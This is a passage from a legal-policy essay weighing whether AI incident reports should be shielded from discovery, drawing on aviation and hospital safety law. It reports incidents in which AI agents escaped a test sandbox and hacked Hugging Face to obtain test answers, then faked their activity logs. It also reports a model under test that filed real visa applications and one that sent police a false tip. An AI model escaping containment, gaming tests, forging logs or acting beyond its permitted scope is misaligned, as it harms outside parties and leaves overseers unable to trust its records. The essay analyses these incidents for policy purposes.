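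Developers describe a similar fear about sharing information with each other and with governments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if companies think it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

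These fears are plausible, but much of the evidence for them comes from the companies that would benefit from a privilege. The legal fear that developers describe in most detail is about antitrust law, and a privilege against discovery would not help with that. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, employees of leading developers often say privately that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason they don't collaborate more.

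OpenAI has not asked for complete protection from lawsuits. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the company's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework as including liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". Developers have also disclosed embarrassing incidents without a privilege. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model under test, unable to load a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government.

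### The case against

Opponents can reply that aviation could do without some evidence because it had extensive other oversight. The FAA licenses pilots and certifies aircraft, and the NTSB investigates crashes whether or not the airline wants it to. AI has little of this oversight, so lawsuits and public records matter more. Tech Policy Press, a policy magazine, published an argument that American tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, already offers a way to decide who pays when models cause harm.

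Critics also worry that a few large firms would control what everyone else knows. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They added that voluntary transparency commitments let companies decide how much to disclose.

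This argument gets some support from OpenAI's handling of the July 2026 incident, in which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised more details three days after first disclosing its role, but gave no timetable. OpenAI later let in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the groups agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how effective its safeguards had been, how far its security had failed or how well it had investigated. A commentary in Lawfare observed that OpenAI had not described the failure as negligence or a badly configured test environment. Outsiders cannot tell whether either description would be fair without access to the underlying documents.

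Secrecy would also exclude some of the expertise that public discussion attracts. Arnold and Llerena write that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the questions that a proper investigation of the incident would need to answer.

Opponents are right that records of earlier near misses are valuable evidence, but lawsuits will seldom reveal them early enough to prevent the first injury, because nobody can sue until somebody is hurt.

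### How far the analogy holds

The FAA's promises to people who report to NASA were meant for pilots who might lose their licences by admitting a mistake. AI engineers have no such licence, and their company normally makes the report. A company has its own reasons to investigate failures, as the Ninth Circuit said of shipping lines in *Dowling*, so it may need less encouragement. It also employs lawyers who can edit the report. Hospitals are a closer comparison, because the Patient Safety Act protects organisations as well as individuals.

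Individual candour still matters in an AI company, though less for establishing what happened, since a model's logs can record its actions without anybody confessing. The logs cannot show why a manager switched off a safeguard or an engineer ignored an alert, and the people involved may be reluctant to write down their reasons.

The small number of AI developers is a bigger problem for the analogy. NASA receives so many reports that removing a few details will usually hide who wrote one, but Khan puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. Anyone who follows the industry would know which company had filed an anonymous report that an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills had escaped from its test environment in June. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. This would work for an annual count of escapes, but other developers could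 not learn what to repair from a count.

Anonymity would be easier if more people could report. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from different parts of the AI supply chain, and note that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Thousands of businesses use AI models, so a hospital or bank could describe a failure without identifying itself, though the report might still reveal whose model had failed.

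AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of NASA. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that NIST run a voluntary reporting hub, because it has technical expertise and does not enforce rules. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which several of the bills in Congress would make the regulator of frontier AI, whereas NASA is separate from the FAA. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends an independent outside body, which could be a government agency or a professional association. The private SAFE exchange would not fill NASA's role as drafted, since it would admit governments only as "non-controlling observers", according to CircleID.

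The most serious difference from aviation is that an AI regulator has no independent source of evidence comparable to radar. The FAA can promise not to use a pilot's report because a controller may have seen the same mistake. A reader commenting on the CircleID article pointed out that an AI oversight body relying on volunteered evidence would not have this advantage. If a developer's report is the only evidence the regulator can get, a promise not to use it gives the developer immunity in practice.

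Outsiders can sometimes detect an incident that reaches them, as Hugging Face did, but they cannot see one that stays inside a developer's network. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have investigative powers for serious events. Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Secretary inspect a developer's records and compel testimony, but only to check compliance with the reporting law. This would partly do what radar does in aviation, provided that the developer has kept the logs and the Secretary knows what to ask for.

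### Logs, transcripts and system cards

Hospital cases often depend on whether a document is an original record or a later analysis. That distinction would be harder to apply to an AI developer, whose documents can be both.

Raw logs of a model's commands and network connections should count as facts, like a patient's chart. The FAA does restrict its own use of flight data, which are also raw records, because airlines would otherwise stop collecting them. But an AI developer needs many of its logs to run and repair its systems. A developer worried about lawsuits could still delete its logs early, but requiring developers to keep them for a fixed period would address that more directly than making them secret.

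Logs can also be wrong. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the OpenAI agents faked parts of their activity logs. The most reliable account of such an incident may be the timeline investigators reconstruct afterwards, which combines facts with judgement. Under the Kentucky ruling in *Kitchen*, a protected analysis stays protected even if it contains facts the plaintiff needs. An AI law that followed this ruling could leave a victim with unreliable logs and no right to see the investigators' timeline.

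A transcript of a model under test should count as evidence of what happened, even if it includes written reasoning that reads like a committee's deliberations. Privilege protects deliberations so that people will speak frankly, and that concern does not apply to a model under test. But if the company uses a second model to investigate the first, the transcript of that investigation serves the same purpose as a safety committee's analysis, and disclosing it could discourage engineers from asking blunt questions.

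Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Evaluation scores are facts, and the developer would normally need them to decide whether to release the model. Drafts of the card contain more opinion. Staff might rate a risk as serious in a draft but moderate in the published version, and a colleague's comment in the margin might explain the change.

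A safety privilege should not cover these drafts. The company wrote them to inform the public, and they could show that it knew the published card was misleading. The Patient Safety Act would protect them only if the company showed that it prepared them for reporting to a safety organisation or as part of its protected analysis. They would fail the sole-purpose test in Moran's bill. Attorney-client privilege might still cover a lawyer's advice on the wording. If the safety team wrote a separate, candid assessment for a protected reporting system, the company would have a better claim to keep that private.

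### What Hugging Face could obtain in a lawsuit

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models in an environment meant to be isolated. Agents built on two of the models, one of them unreleased, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, told the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause five days later.

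Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face and OpenAI at first gave materially different accounts of how the break-in happened, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI later contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) describes.

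California's emergency services office said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, although the state's attorney general opened an investigation. Moran's bill would probably have required a report if the Commerce Secretary had designated the models. It covers capabilities that could materially help serious cyberattacks, and that category has no exception for behaviour during tests.

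Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI anyway. The table shows which of OpenAI's documents it could probably get if American law treated AI incidents like aviation incidents reported to NASA's ASRS, like hospital errors, or as Moran proposes. The hospital column assumes Congress has created an AI equivalent of a patient safety organization.

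| Document | ASRS-type rules | Patient safety statute | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | Yes | Yes, as original records | Yes |
| OpenAI's internal analysis | Yes, unless another privilege covers it | No, if OpenAI did it within its protected system | Yes, unless OpenAI did it solely for the report or another privilege covers it |
| Report to the government | Yes, from OpenAI's own copy | Yes if another law required it; no if OpenAI prepared it for the safety organisation | No |
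| Notice to Hugging Face | Already has it and can use it | Already has it and can use it, if OpenAI wrote it as an ordinary notice | Already has it and can use it |

Rules like those of the ASRS would leave Hugging Face with the most evidence, because they restrict the regulator and the body that collects reports but not plaintiffs. They might also fail to protect OpenAI from the regulator, because the FAA's promise excludes accidents and crimes. An AI version with the same exclusions would mainly help with earlier near misses.

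Those earlier events could decide the case. Hugging Face has its own records of more than 17,000 attack events, so it can prove the break-in without OpenAI's help. It would have more trouble proving that OpenAI had been careless. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, explains that the federal computer-fraud law requires intent and that nobody at OpenAI intended the hack. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the company's liability under that law as an open question. A negligence claim would be the obvious alternative.

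To prove negligence, Hugging Face would want to know what warnings OpenAI had and how it responded. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but METR and Redwood's investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June. Under ASRS-type rules, Hugging Face could demand the May alerts and any analysis of them. Under the hospital model, it could get the alerts but perhaps not the analysis. Moran's bill would fall between the two, because it would protect a report about the May activity but not an analysis that OpenAI also used to fix the problem.

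The hospital model could also have made cooperation harder. To share its protected analysis with Hugging Face for the joint investigation, OpenAI would have needed written consent from everyone the law treated as a provider, possibly including individual engineers. METR and Redwood might have needed similar permission to publish their findings.

Victims need less of this evidence if they don't have to prove carelessness. In a law review article, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a negligence claim reach a jury without further evidence of fault when a model does something closely resembling a serious crime or deliberate wrong. The argument in Tech Policy Press goes further by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which a company can be liable even if it took care. If Congress adopted either rule, it could protect a developer's internal analysis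 with much less harm to victims' claims. Under today's rules, a broad privilege would hide much of the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove negligence.

### Narrower designs

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite choices. They suggest a separate system for each. Congress could also limit a privilege so that it encourages some reports without hiding everything a victim might need.

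#### A use restriction without a bar on discovery

The government could promise not to punish a developer based on its report, but still let plaintiffs demand the company's copy. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 works roughly this way. Croxton and colleagues propose a similar plan for AI. They would keep sensitive details confidential and try to prevent retribution against organisations that volunteer reports, but they do not propose a bar on discovery.

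This design takes nothing from victims and would make a developer less wary of speaking to its regulator. But it would give a company that mainly fears lawsuits little added reason to be candid. The government would also need the power to inspect logs, because otherwise its promise could prevent it from enforcing the law at all.

#### Protection for employees only

Congress could instead protect the engineer who makes a report, but not the company. Croxton and colleagues propose that employees who report credible threats be protected from retaliation by current or former employers. A broader version would also protect colleagues named in the report, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, as the EU's aviation regulation does.

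Protecting individual employees from punishment when they report mistakes fits the evidence from aviation better than a corporate privilege does, because pilots and controllers seem to fear punishment more than a lawsuit against their employer. It also would not disadvantage plaintiffs. The main drawback is that employers would find it harder to dismiss someone for a careless mistake. However, the company would still decide what to put in its official report, and its lawyers would have as much reason as before to keep it short.

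#### Protection for near misses but not for harm

Several proposals treat near misses differently from serious harm. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter, Jeanmarie, who would require companies to report deaths and other grave events but let them choose whether to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum also thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better. These proposals concern which reports should be compulsory, but Congress could use the same distinction to decide which reports to privilege.

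The privilege would then cover the reports that a company can most easily avoid making. Anyone hurt in an incident could still get its records, but might not get those of the near misses that preceded it. If OpenAI had reported its May activity as a near miss, for example, Hugging Face could have lost some of its best evidence of what OpenAI knew.

Companies and victims would also argue about what counts as harm. Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion and secure its systems, although nobody was injured. A law that counted only physical injury would treat the intrusion as a near miss. Counting any loss to an outsider as harm would be fairer to victims and easier for courts to apply.

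#### Loss of protection for concealment or failure to fix

A developer could keep its privilege only if it reported promptly and truthfully and fixed the problem. The FAA already requires companies that disclose their own violations to correct them. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill in Congress, has a related condition. To receive the bill's antitrust protection, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address a listed security risk, according to Just Security.

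This condition would address much of the objection to protecting near misses. If a company reported a weakness, did nothing and then hurt somebody through the same weakness, the victim could use the earlier report. But a company could not be sure when it reported that a judge would later accept its repair as adequate. It is also harder to verify that a model's behaviour has changed than that a runway has been repainted. An agency could reduce the uncertainty by approving a repair plan and setting a deadline.

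The starting point of the reporting deadline also needs care. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay. If the reporting period begins when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely reads its logs can leave an incident unreported for months and still comply. The deadline would work better alongside a duty to review logs regularly.

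#### Expiry with review

The privilege could also expire after, say, five years unless Congress renews it. The 2015 cyber act set a precedent for this, but none of the AI bills described earlier would put an expiry date on a privilege for incident reports. A related proposal in the CircleID article would make the lessons from confidential reports public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, open to review and limited in time.

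An expiry date would make it easier to correct mistakes in the privilege as the field changes. It would also make the protection less dependable as the date approached, although Congress could keep earlier reports protected, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

Reviewers could take the incidents that victims, auditors or journalists discovered independently and calculate the share that developers had already reported. Counting reports alone would be of little use, because the number can rise for many reasons. If the share did not rise after the privilege took effect, Congress would have good reason to let the privilege expire.
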